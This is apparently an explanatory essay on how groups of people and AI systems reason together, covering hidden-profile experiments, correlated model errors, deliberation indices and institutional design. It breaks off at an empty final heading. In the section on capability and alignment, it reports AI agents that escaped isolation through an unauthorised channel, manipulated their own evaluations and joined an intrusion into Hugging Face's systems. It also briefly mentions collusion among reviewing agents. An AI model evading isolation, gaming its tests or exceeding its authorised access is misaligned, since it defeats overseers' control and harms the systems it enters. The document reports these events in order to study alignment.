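# Improving how people and AI systems reason together: institutions, tools and norms

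## How groups of people and AI systems reason together

In collective reasoning, a group gathers evidence, weighs reasons and reaches a judgement or decision. Juries, newsrooms, hospital teams and whole scientific fields do it, and psychologists, economists and network scientists have studied it for decades. In recent years, such groups have begun to include AI systems as members. Most of these systems are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer and write in ordinary language. A hybrid group is one whose contributing members include both people and AI systems.

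When a patient arrives on a hospital ward with fever and chest pain, a consultant, a junior doctor and a nurse may each have some of the relevant information, and a diagnostic AI may read the notes and test results and return a ranked list of possible illnesses. The ward has to turn these four contributions into one treatment plan. It could use aggregation, which means combining judgements by a rule, such as a formula that merges each member's ranking of the illnesses. Or it could use deliberation, in which members exchange reasons before they decide. Most real groups do some of both. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, make much the same distinction between the "wisdom of crowds", which pools independent judgements, and collective intelligence, which arises when members respond and adapt to one another.

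How the ward does this depends on its institutions and its norms. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that turns individual contributions into a collective outcome. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, divides institutions into four kinds of rule: who may see and report what, which reports count as evidence, how the group updates its shared record, and how that record is presented to whoever decides. On the ward these might be the nurse's right to enter an observation, the requirement for a laboratory result before anyone writes "confirmed", the patient's chart, and the one-page summary that the consultant reads. A norm is a looser, shared expectation about how members should behave, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, a ward's form can include a box for objections even though the norm is that juniors leave it empty.

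### Memory, attention and reasoning

Any group that reasons has to remember things, direct its attention and decide what it is trying to achieve. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) builds a framework for groups of people and AI systems on these three functions.

For a group's memory to work, members need to know who knows what, though they don't each need to know everything. A junior doctor can then ask the pharmacist about a drug interaction instead of guessing. Psychologists call this shared directory a transactive memory system. A group can handle only as much information as its members can jointly attend to, so they also need some sense of who is busy and what matters most. Gupta and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean mainly choosing and revising joint goals. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of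 human–AI teaming for decision making*, use the word more broadly, to cover interpreting evidence, settling conflicts between values and catching errors.

People and AI systems bring different strengths to each function. The comparison below follows Gonzalez and colleagues and a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*.

| Function | People | AI systems |
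|---|---|---|
| Memory | Limited and reconstructive, but rich in context and practical know-how | Vast and fast, but sometimes out of date or simply invented |
| Attention | Narrow and prone to fatigue, but good at noticing what does not fit | Tireless and parallel, but weak on situations nobody foresaw, and prone to false alarms |
| Reasoning | Slow and open to bias, but able to take responsibility | Fast and consistent, but opaque, and capable of confident error |

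The entries on what AI systems do badly go out of date quickly because the models keep improving. The entry on responsibility should stay accurate longest because it depends more on law and custom than on what the models can do.

Tools that support one of these functions can also weaken it. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a dashboard that tracked each team member's expertise. In teams small enough for people to keep track unaided, the dashboard worsened both the group's shared thinking and its performance. They expect a similar risk from software that assigns everyone's work, because people who don't need to notice what their colleagues are doing stop noticing, and may also lose motivation.

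### Two recurring trade-offs

A group has to divide its effort between searching widely and settling on the best answer so far, which organisation theorists call exploration and exploitation. A hospital ward that keeps six diagnoses open orders more tests and starts treatment late, while one that commits to pneumonia in the first ten minutes treats early but may miss a blood clot in the lung. Neither approach is better in general. Hemmatian and colleagues conclude from decades of experiments and simulations that tightly connected groups do well on easy problems because a good answer spreads fast. Looser groups, in which some members keep searching after others have settled, do better on hard problems, which have many tempting wrong answers.

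Groups also face a trade-off between fast communication and cross-checking. For example, reading a drug order back to the doctor takes a nurse a few seconds and catches mistakes. This trade-off is linked to the previous one, because faster communication also tends to make groups settle on an answer sooner.

People who work together usually skip most such repetition and rely on what they already have in common. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that this works poorly between a person and an AI system. People who leave things unsaid and trust the system to fill the gaps tend to get poor results, while explicit instructions and frequent verification work better. A manager looking for savings might therefore cut the repetition that keeps the group accurate.

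### Why groups fail

A single case conference can show the usual failures of group reasoning. The consultant speaks first and says pneumonia. The junior doctor was leaning towards a clot, but defers. Everyone agrees within a minute, and the meeting ends before the nurse mentions that the patient got off a long flight yesterday, which nobody else knew. Copying, dominance by one voice, premature consensus and unshared information all contributed, and each made the others worse.

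Research on copying and dominance gives little reason to treat agreement as a sign of truth. When people can see one another's estimates, their opinions become less varied, and in the experiments that Hemmatian and colleagues review, groups became less accurate and more confident. Connected groups reliably reach consensus, but that consensus tends to be accurate only when influence is spread widely enough that a few prominent members cannot sway everyone else.

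Psychologists study how groups handle unshared information with a task called the hidden profile, in which each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a version in which groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, every member saw four shared facts and two private ones, so the group had ten in total. The private facts pointed each member towards a different candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling them. The groups discussed the candidates by text chat for at least five minutes and earned a bonus if all three members chose correctly. Among groups without any help, 15 of 46 (32.6 percent) succeeded, about the same rate as if each group had agreed on a candidate at random. On average, these groups mentioned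 only 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate.

That result is typical. Han notes that across 65 earlier studies, groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unique ones, and they solved hidden profiles far less often than groups that had the full information from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites tests in which groups made up entirely of language models showed many of the same failures when each model held a private clue.

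Evidence on human groups reviewed by Cui and Yasseri suggests that abler members would not fix this. A group's general ability across tasks is only weakly linked to the average intelligence of its members, or to that of its most intelligent member, and is associated with members' social sensitivity and how evenly they take turns. Han tested the idea on AI systems with a puzzle in which 16 clue cards together identified one answer out of 12. Three AI workers with two cards each led to the right answer 26 percent of the time. This rose to 96 percent with four cards each, and to 100 percent when four workers covered all 16 cards exactly once. A small model working under rules for pooling and verifying the clues beat a model roughly nine times its size, working without those rules, by 58 percentage points.

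These artificial puzzles were designed to have a pooling problem, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what would happen on a ward. The logic is more likely to apply there, because even a stronger reasoner, which makes better use of the evidence it receives, cannot use a clue that never reaches it. Han also expects good rules to lose their advantage wherever a stronger model can do the same pooling by itself.

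### What changes when members are AI systems

An AI system can read a patient's whole record in seconds, and running it again costs little. One person can therefore direct many AI agents. These are AI systems, usually built around a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Hemmatian and colleagues predict that output will grow with the number of agents while the checking piles up on the one person. They also predict that an AI system at the centre of a group will push the group to agree early on hard problems, unless someone deliberately builds in variety or human-paced pauses. They call both predictions conjectures, and few experiments on groups of people and AI systems have tested them.

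Anyone can run a hundred copies of one AI model under different names and reset them between cases, which is impossible with a human expert such as a cardiologist. When a group includes such copies, the number of members who agree no longer measures how many separate minds have looked at the question.

Members of a group have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same questions, which makes their agreement weak evidence. Even models from different companies have correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate pairs shared more of their errors, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations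 of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning methods as possible explanations, though some answers may also have leaked into the training data.

When people use several models as a panel, shared errors reduce how much each additional model contributes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Mixing models from different suppliers only partly solves this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent under one way of reading the models'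 verdicts, and rose slightly under another. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models and found that gains came from combining models that failed on different questions, while adding more models did little by itself.

People and machines fail on different questions, which is the best argument for hybrid groups. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 2,133 written medical cases for which they had more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians. They then used a formula to merge the ranked lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and more accurate sources. Mixed groups were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone. When a model missed the right diagnosis altogether, an individual physician named it 30 to 38 percent of the time, even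 though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

The study has two limitations for hospitals. First, its models date from the GPT-4 generation, and physicians may not make up for the errors of today's models as often. Second, the physicians and models never talked, so the study is evidence for combining their separate answers. People on a real ward also deliberate, which allows copying and deference. Gonzalez and colleagues describe the wider evidence on human–AI teams as mixed, with some teams outperforming both people and machines working alone and badly designed ones doing worse than either.

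AI members of a group also have little to lose by being wrong. A doctor who is often wrong loses standing with colleagues, so she has reason to be careful about what she says. Any reputation an AI system has belongs mostly to the product and its maker. The copy used on a ward bears no consequences, and a person remains answerable for the decision. People respond to this difference. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that people may expect a machine partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. They describe an experiment with a repeated cooperation game in which bots drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but the advantage disappeared once the players learned that they were facing bots. Telling people which members are machines can therefore reduce cooperation, though a designer may still choose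 to do so.

### Use in 2026, and the choices a designer faces

AI use at work is common but takes up a small share of working hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports survey estimates that 45.2 percent of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7 percent six months earlier, and that this use accounted for about 6.3 percent of all working hours. Fewer US employees, 28 percent, said they used AI at least weekly, according to *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026).

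Much of this use seems to be solitary. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users told the polling company Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how they collaborate. That may be changing. Córdova and colleagues point out that individuals increasingly bring AI assistants into meetings, and that organisations have begun to add shared assistants to the workspaces where teams talk.

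A hospital that wants its staff and AI systems to reason well together has to make several choices, and the early ones constrain the rest. It must set the goal, since the most accurate procedure may not be the fastest or the one that staff and patients accept. It must decide how much to design in advance and how much to leave to the habits that wards develop on their own. It must also decide how to collect judgements, including whether doctors commit to a view before they see the AI system's list of possible diagnoses. For the discussion itself, it must settle who speaks, in what order, and whether an AI system should summarise or steer. Someone has to check the resulting claims by tracing them to a test result or a published trial. Staff need norms for when to rely on the system and when to challenge it, and the system needs norms too, such as stating how uncertain its answers are. When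 a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, such as a missed clot, the ward needs a way to find out which step failed and change it before the next case.

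## Deciding what counts as better collective reasoning

A hospital ward that starts using a diagnostic AI may make more accurate diagnoses but reduce its case conferences to a quick look at the AI's output. Whether the ward now reasons better depends on what the hospital wanted. It could want accuracy, or calibration, meaning that the group's confidence matches how often it is right. It could want good discussion, agreement between people who usually disagree, decisions that staff and patients accept as legitimate, or faster and cheaper decisions. It could also want staff who can still make a diagnosis when the system is down.

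These goals often conflict. A second reader for every scan catches mistakes but delays treatment, and doctors who hear from everyone in a long meeting may settle on a worse diagnosis than the best of them would have given alone. Each goal therefore needs its own measure, though every measure is incomplete.

### Accuracy and calibration

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of cases the group gets right. That share depends heavily on which cases the group sees, so a ward that treats mostly ordinary pneumonia will look better than one that receives the puzzling referrals. A doctor who was 55 percent sure also scores the same as one who was 99 percent sure.

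The Brier score takes confidence into account by squaring the gap between a forecast and the outcome, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the more confident forecast scores worse. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

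The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a doctor believes that the chance of a blood clot is p but reports f. Her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². She can change only the second term, which is smallest when she reports what she believes.

Calibration alone is a weaker test. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a clot. One doctor gives every patient a 20 percent chance. A second doctor gives 20 patients an 80 percent chance, and 16 of them have a clot. She gives the other 80 a 5 percent chance, and 4 of them have one. Both doctors are perfectly calibrated, but only the second has helped anyone decide whom to scan. The first doctor's Brier score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.07, where lower is better.

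The Brier score also has limits. It gives the same penalty to a missed clot and an equally confident false alarm, although the missed clot is more likely to kill the patient. Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some questions are harder. The score also requires that someone eventually learn the outcome, so it can't be used for questions such as whether the hospital should close its night clinic.

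### The quality of a discussion

When a question has no checkable answer, political scientists often assess how people argue. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues built the Discourse Quality Index in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of fair argument. Coders split a debate into speeches and keep only the parts that contain a demand (a proposal about what the group should or should not do). They code each speech on seven categories.

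| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to the interests of particular groups | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
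| Respect for others' demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a fixed position | 2: offers a compromise that fits the agenda |

The level of justification, for example, measures how fully a speaker supports a proposal. A manager who says only "close the night clinic" gets a 0. If she adds that the nurses are tired, she gets a 1, because she has given a reason without connecting it to the proposal. If she explains that closing the clinic would free the four nurses who now work double shifts, she gets a 2, because the inference is complete. A second complete argument earns a 3.

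Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a 1998 debate in the British House of Commons about policy for women. Two coders agreed on 91.5 percent of judgements (461 of 504), but on only 73 percent of those about the level of justification. Both had helped design the index, so new coders may agree less often. Combining the codes into one number is harder. In that debate, speeches that scored well on other categories tended to score worse on respect for others' demands. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a standard way to combine the categories as a drawback of the index. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that there is also no threshold for a high or low score.

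The index also omits two important things: sincerity, because coders cannot observe it, and the substance of the arguments. A speaker can score highly by making a courteous, well-structured case for something false.

A high score for deliberation quality does not show that participants listened to each other. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), groups of six AI agents, each playing a Korean citizen, discussed policy over three rounds. In a control condition, each agent saw only its own earlier turns. The control groups scored at least as high on justification, common good and respect as the groups whose agents could respond to each other. Human groups may behave differently, but the same index cannot be the only evidence that a group with AI members deliberated.

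Language models now do some of the coding too, as in the experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Shizgal and colleagues argue that when models from different developers give a debate similar scores, the coding scheme is probably reliable, but the shared errors described in the previous section weaken that argument. Shizgal and colleagues also compared the scores with a separate rating of quality that people had checked, and found rank correlations above 0.58.

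Group reasoning can also be judged by whether members come to share an understanding of why they disagree. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) measures this with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a set of considerations, such as "the clinic serves people who cannot come by day", and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers compute the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between those two correlations. Two people who agree on the options (a correlation of 0.9) but hardly at all on the considerations (0.1) have a gap of 0.8 and score −0.6. Two people who disagree equally on both score 1, the maximum, even though they want different policies.

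The two indices can give quite different results. Flechtner reports that in 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the quality of the talk was comparable to that of human deliberation, but gains on the Deliberative Reason Index were small and mostly confined to the more tractable topics. The Deliberative Reason Index also doesn't assess which considerations are true, so a group that reasons consistently from a shared mistake can get a perfect score.

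### Agreement across divides

Counting total support favours the larger camp. Bridging instead ranks contributions by their support among people who usually disagree. One simple version scores each contribution by its lowest approval rate in any camp. Suppose equal numbers of a hospital's doctors and managers vote on two statements about the night clinic. The first is approved by 95 percent of doctors and 30 percent of managers, and the second by 60 percent of each group. The first has more total support, 62.5 percent to 60, but the second has the higher bridging score, 60 to 30.

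Such a score shows that a statement is acceptable to both camps, given what they know, but not that it is true. Doctors and managers who haven't seen the attendance figures may both wrongly believe that few patients use the clinic at night, just as groups in hidden-profile experiments can agree on the wrong candidate. A statement such as "the hospital should use its resources wisely" would also score very well, because it commits nobody to anything. The same caution applies to endorsements of statements drafted by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, and to the helpfulness ratings that decide which Community Notes appear on social media posts.

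Researchers also measure convergence, for example by comparing the distance between the two most extreme opinions in a group before and after discussion. Opinions can converge because people heard a good argument or because they deferred to whoever spoke first. Li and colleagues do not treat opinion change as good or bad in itself, since it might come from careful reconsideration or from an AI system steering people.

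### Legitimacy, cost and unaided skill

A decision procedure is legitimate to the extent that the people bound by its results find it acceptable. The obvious way to measure this is a survey, and the most informative answers come from people who didn't get the decision they wanted. If a manager wanted a clinic closed and it stayed open, but she still thinks the process was fair, her answer is better evidence of legitimacy than that of a doctor who wanted it open. But people may accept a procedure because they don't know how it works. If patients approve of a diagnostic panel without knowing that an AI system ranked the options, their approval is poor evidence that they would accept the procedure if they knew.

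Simple measures of speed and cost, such as minutes to a decision or staff hours per case, can leave out later work and harm. A ward may reach a diagnosis ten minutes sooner but then spend an hour checking the AI system's reasoning, or miss a clot that harms the patient much later. The time to diagnosis would not include that extra hour or reflect the harm.

To find out what members can still do without the AI, someone has to test them without it, because their performance with it is a poor substitute. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which 667 people answered questions alone and then with a language model. Ability alone and ability with the model overlapped only partly, with a correlation of 0.64 at most, so the people who did best alone did not always do best with the model.

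Switching the system off can also reveal changes in how people treat one another. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other. Some had automatic braking or steering. The researchers kept observing after the assistance ended and found effects on reciprocity that they would have missed by measuring only immediate performance. However, a bad result on a single switch-off test may reflect a few minutes' confusion instead of lost skill. Repeated tests and a comparison group that never had the system help to separate the two.

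### Better than what?

Once a hospital has chosen an outcome, it still needs a baseline. A team of doctors with an AI system might do better than doctors alone but worse than the AI system alone, and a study that made only the first comparison would report a success.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

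| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was stronger alone | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended content such as text or images. The gain for creation tasks was estimated from only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

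The last two rows matter most for a hospital. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI system 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. On identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI system 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In more than 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. If so, the combination will do worse than the AI alone on more tasks as AI systems improve.

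Newer evidence mostly fits the earlier results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding was exploratory and other differences between the experiments might explain it. The pooled figures also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, which are not interchangeable in practical decisions. AI agents did the screening and data extraction with only small human checks, so some errors probably got through.

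Some combinations of people and AI are exceptions to this average. In data that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, people alone answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly and the model GPT-4o alone answered 71 percent, but people working with GPT-4o beat both baselines. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older dataset, in which people received AI advice but could not reply to it, the combination did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Back-and-forth conversation may explain the difference, though the two datasets also used different tasks and AI systems. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026, which leave people less to add. In the diagnosis study by Zöller and colleagues, mixed groups of physicians and models also beat both baselines, without any conversation.

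The stricter baseline is not always the right one. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, AI alone is not an option, and the practical question is whether the system helps her. Measuring the AI alone is still worthwhile, because it shows how much the requirement reduces accuracy and whether the doctor is overruling good advice. A hospital that introduces an AI system and a new meeting format together also needs to test the new format without the AI, or it will not know which of them helped.

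### Capability and alignment

A group can also become better at reaching goals that nobody gave it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) distinguishes collective capability, meaning what a population of AI agents can accomplish, from collective alignment, meaning whether its activities stay within the goals and limits that humans set.

His example is an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were meant to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up tasks and achieved results that isolated agents probably could not have. They also organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had become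 more capable but less aligned, so measuring only their output would have shown an improvement.

Törnberg proposes testing institutions by running matched populations of AI agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, under different rules. For example, one population might assess research papers independently while another discusses them first. Repeated runs can then isolate the effect of the rule, which is hard in human societies because rules, people and history vary together. Researchers could measure capability by planting known errors in papers and counting how many each population finds. They could measure alignment by checking whether agents keep to authorised goals and resist unauthorised coordination.

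This is a proposal, and its results would not automatically carry over to groups that mix people and AI systems. Nobody can run the same nurses through two versions of a ward from an identical starting point. Researchers can randomly assign people to different rules, but they then need many groups to average out the differences between groups.

Such a test also cannot settle whether the goals are legitimate, as Törnberg acknowledges. If one hospital tells its agents to free beds as fast as possible and another tells them to keep every patient until discharge is clearly safe, rules that made agents obey faithfully would get the same high alignment score in both. The experiment measures only how closely the agents follow the goal they are given, so more runs cannot show that the goal was good or that the right people chose it. An experiment can still reveal a goal's effects, such as more readmissions,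 and that may change people's minds. But deciding whether a goal is legitimate means asking who set it, whether the people affected had a say, and how they can challenge it.

### A checklist for judging an improvement

A hospital, or anyone reading a claim that some tool improves group reasoning, can ask five questions.

1. Which outcome should improve, and which others must not get worse? A ward might aim for fewer missed clots while setting a limit on the time to treatment.
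2. What is the baseline? Ideally the comparison includes people alone, AI alone and the two together, on the same cases.
3. Over what period? A first-week result may reflect novelty, and lost skills may take months to show, so the ward should test again later, with the system both on and off.
4. Who judges? A model should not grade its own work. Jang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6-sol rated the justifications in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while judges from other model families gave them 1.95.
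5. How could someone game the measure? Forecasters can improve a Brier score by choosing easy questions. Törnberg describes a scheme in which those who run AI research agents earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others' work, and warns that it could produce superficial reviews or collusion. One remedy he suggests is to review the reviews.

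## Whether to design these institutions or let them emerge

A hospital that knows what it wants from a diagnostic AI still has to decide how many rules to write for using it. It could issue a protocol that fixes who consults the system, when, and what happens if a doctor disagrees with it. Or it could install the system, let each ward develop its own habits, and copy the ones that seem to work. People were debating these two approaches long before AI, and both sides have good arguments.

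### The case for design

Developers often train language models to behave well with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, in which good behaviour comes from lasting roles and norms. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They argue that an agent's identity should likewise matter less than whether it can carry out its role.

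Some of these roles would exist to check others. A labour department's AI system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while a court's AI system might examine whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues think that human regulators with spreadsheets are unlikely to catch collusion among AI-assisted traders. They also think that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, so both people and AI systems would have roles in these institutions.

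This argument rests on an analogy and is not backed by a trial of such an institution. Courts also depend on things that a job description leaves out, such as a judge's years of training and her dislike of being overturned on appeal. If the auditing system tends to make the same errors as the system it audits, the audit will miss some of them.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops new ways to govern technology, argues that people can remake markets, nation states, courts and standards bodies because people created them to pursue shared goals. It would be surprising if humanity had already found the best ways to make collective decisions. The project also points out that declining to design anything leaves the existing default in place. For new technology, that default is usually a start-up funded by venture capital, which suits fast growth better than public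 accountability.

The project accepts that central planning has a poor record, partly because planners struggle to gather representative information. It also says that many promising mechanisms lack data on how well they work in different settings. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) proposes linking policy meetings to computer models, with AI carrying information between them, but calls the benefit of such deliberately designed processes a hypothesis that still needs evidence.

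### The case for emergence

The classic argument against relying on a central designer is that the designer would lack the necessary knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) observed that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle, which ship is half empty, or who could do a job better than the person now doing it. Each person has only some of this knowledge. A central planner would need it in the form of statistics, which lump together things whose differences matter for specific decisions. Circumstances may also change before a report reaches the planner. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make many of the decisions.

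That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's answer was the price system. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Almost none of them need to know what happened, because they can learn from the price how scarce tin has become, which is all they need for their own decisions.

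Hayek thought the dispute over planning was about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should each plan for themselves, not about whether to plan at all. He also conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. In a hospital, this would allow a national guideline on treating blood clots, while the nurse who knows that tonight's scanner queue is three hours long decides which patient to send first.

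Hayek's account also weakens the inference that because people made these institutions, they can remake them. He thought that people had stumbled upon the price system and learned to use it without understanding it. If he was right, a reformer who replaces such an institution may remove functions that nobody knew it had. This is a reason for care, but it does not show that evolved institutions are best. Hayek himself rejected the idea that the system best suited to modern civilisation had grown up by a miracle.

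The argument differs for hybrid groups in two ways. First, language models can read free text, so a central system no longer has to reduce a nurse's observations to a number. Brookings suggests that AI could record discussions as they happen and organise the reasons and assumptions in them. This reduces Hayek's problem, but it doesn't capture knowledge that nobody has said aloud or written down. Second, a group working out a diagnosis has nothing like a price to reveal its mistakes. A manufacturer who misjudges the tin market soon notices because he loses money, but a ward that adopts a bad habit from the ward next door may never find out.

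### Rules that their users revise

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where each user gains by taking a little more but everyone loses if they all do. Many communities had managed such resources for generations without a central authority or private ownership. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists features the lasting arrangements had in common, including clear boundaries, rules that fitted local conditions, and monitors who checked on both the resource and its users. Most people affected by the rules could also help change them, so these institutions were designed by people who had to live with the results.

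Ostrom and her colleagues also tested self-made rules in the laboratory. Groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less when everybody overused it. People who could not communicate overused it badly. When the researchers let them pay to fine one another, they fined so often that the costs used up much of the benefit. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return. Some of that success may be due to the kind of group that chooses to do this, but field evidence also favors self-governance. In Nepal, irrigation systems governed by farmers were in better repair than government-run ones, shared water more fairly and produced more food.

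Ostrom did not think that self-government always works, and many of the groups she studied failed. Her findings also transfer better to the people in a hybrid group than to its AI agents. An agent may not exist a week after it helps write a foolish rule, so it may never bear the consequences the way farmers do when a water rule they voted for leaves their fields dry.

Users also need a way to tell whether a new rule is working. In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) wanted governments to try reforms, measure the results, and then keep, change or drop them. His main example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But 1955 had been a record year for deaths, which was probably why the crackdown happened, and an unusually bad year is likely to be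 followed by a better one whatever anyone does. Deaths had also fluctuated before, and the 1956 drop was only slightly larger than some earlier ones. Campbell still concluded that the crackdown had done some good, partly because deaths stopped rising from year to year afterwards.

A hospital could easily make the governor's mistake by introducing an AI system after a terrible month and crediting it with a recovery that might have happened anyway. Campbell suggested introducing a reform in stages and choosing the order of the units at random, so that the units still waiting serve as a comparison.

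He thought the bigger obstacle was political. "Trapped" administrators have promised that a reform will work, so they cannot risk an honest evaluation. "Experimental" administrators commit to solving the problem. They say missed clots are a serious matter, and that they will try one procedure for a fixed period and have another ready if it fails, so a bad result doesn't threaten their jobs.

### Designed and accidental agent economies

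The choice is less clear-cut when nobody controls the whole system. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They classify these markets by whether their origin is intentional or emergent, and by their permeability, meaning how much events inside and outside the market can affect each other.

| | Impermeable | Permeable |
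|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | A sealed market that researchers build to test agents safely | A purpose-built market whose agents also deal with people and ordinary businesses |
| **Emergent** | A separate market that forms because agents and people find it hard to trade with each other | Agents simply join the existing economy |

Unless something changes, Tomašev and colleagues expect an economy of AI agents to emerge unplanned and closely connected to the human economy. They warn that a crisis among agents could spread to the human economy before people could react, and cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. One of their proposals is a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. They do not want complete separation, because a sealed market would be useless to people outside it.

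They also identify a difficulty that is often left out of general arguments for design. No single company or government controls how permeable the agent economy is, because that depends on the choices of all of them together. Designing it intentionally therefore requires many parties to agree first, which is itself a problem of collective reasoning. A hospital's task is easier because it can decide by itself whether its agents may exchange messages with a supplier's agents.

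The 2010 flash crash is weaker evidence for designing these institutions than it may seem, because stock exchanges already had detailed rules. It is better evidence that designers fail to foresee how fast automated traders will react to one another.

### Debate that nobody asked for

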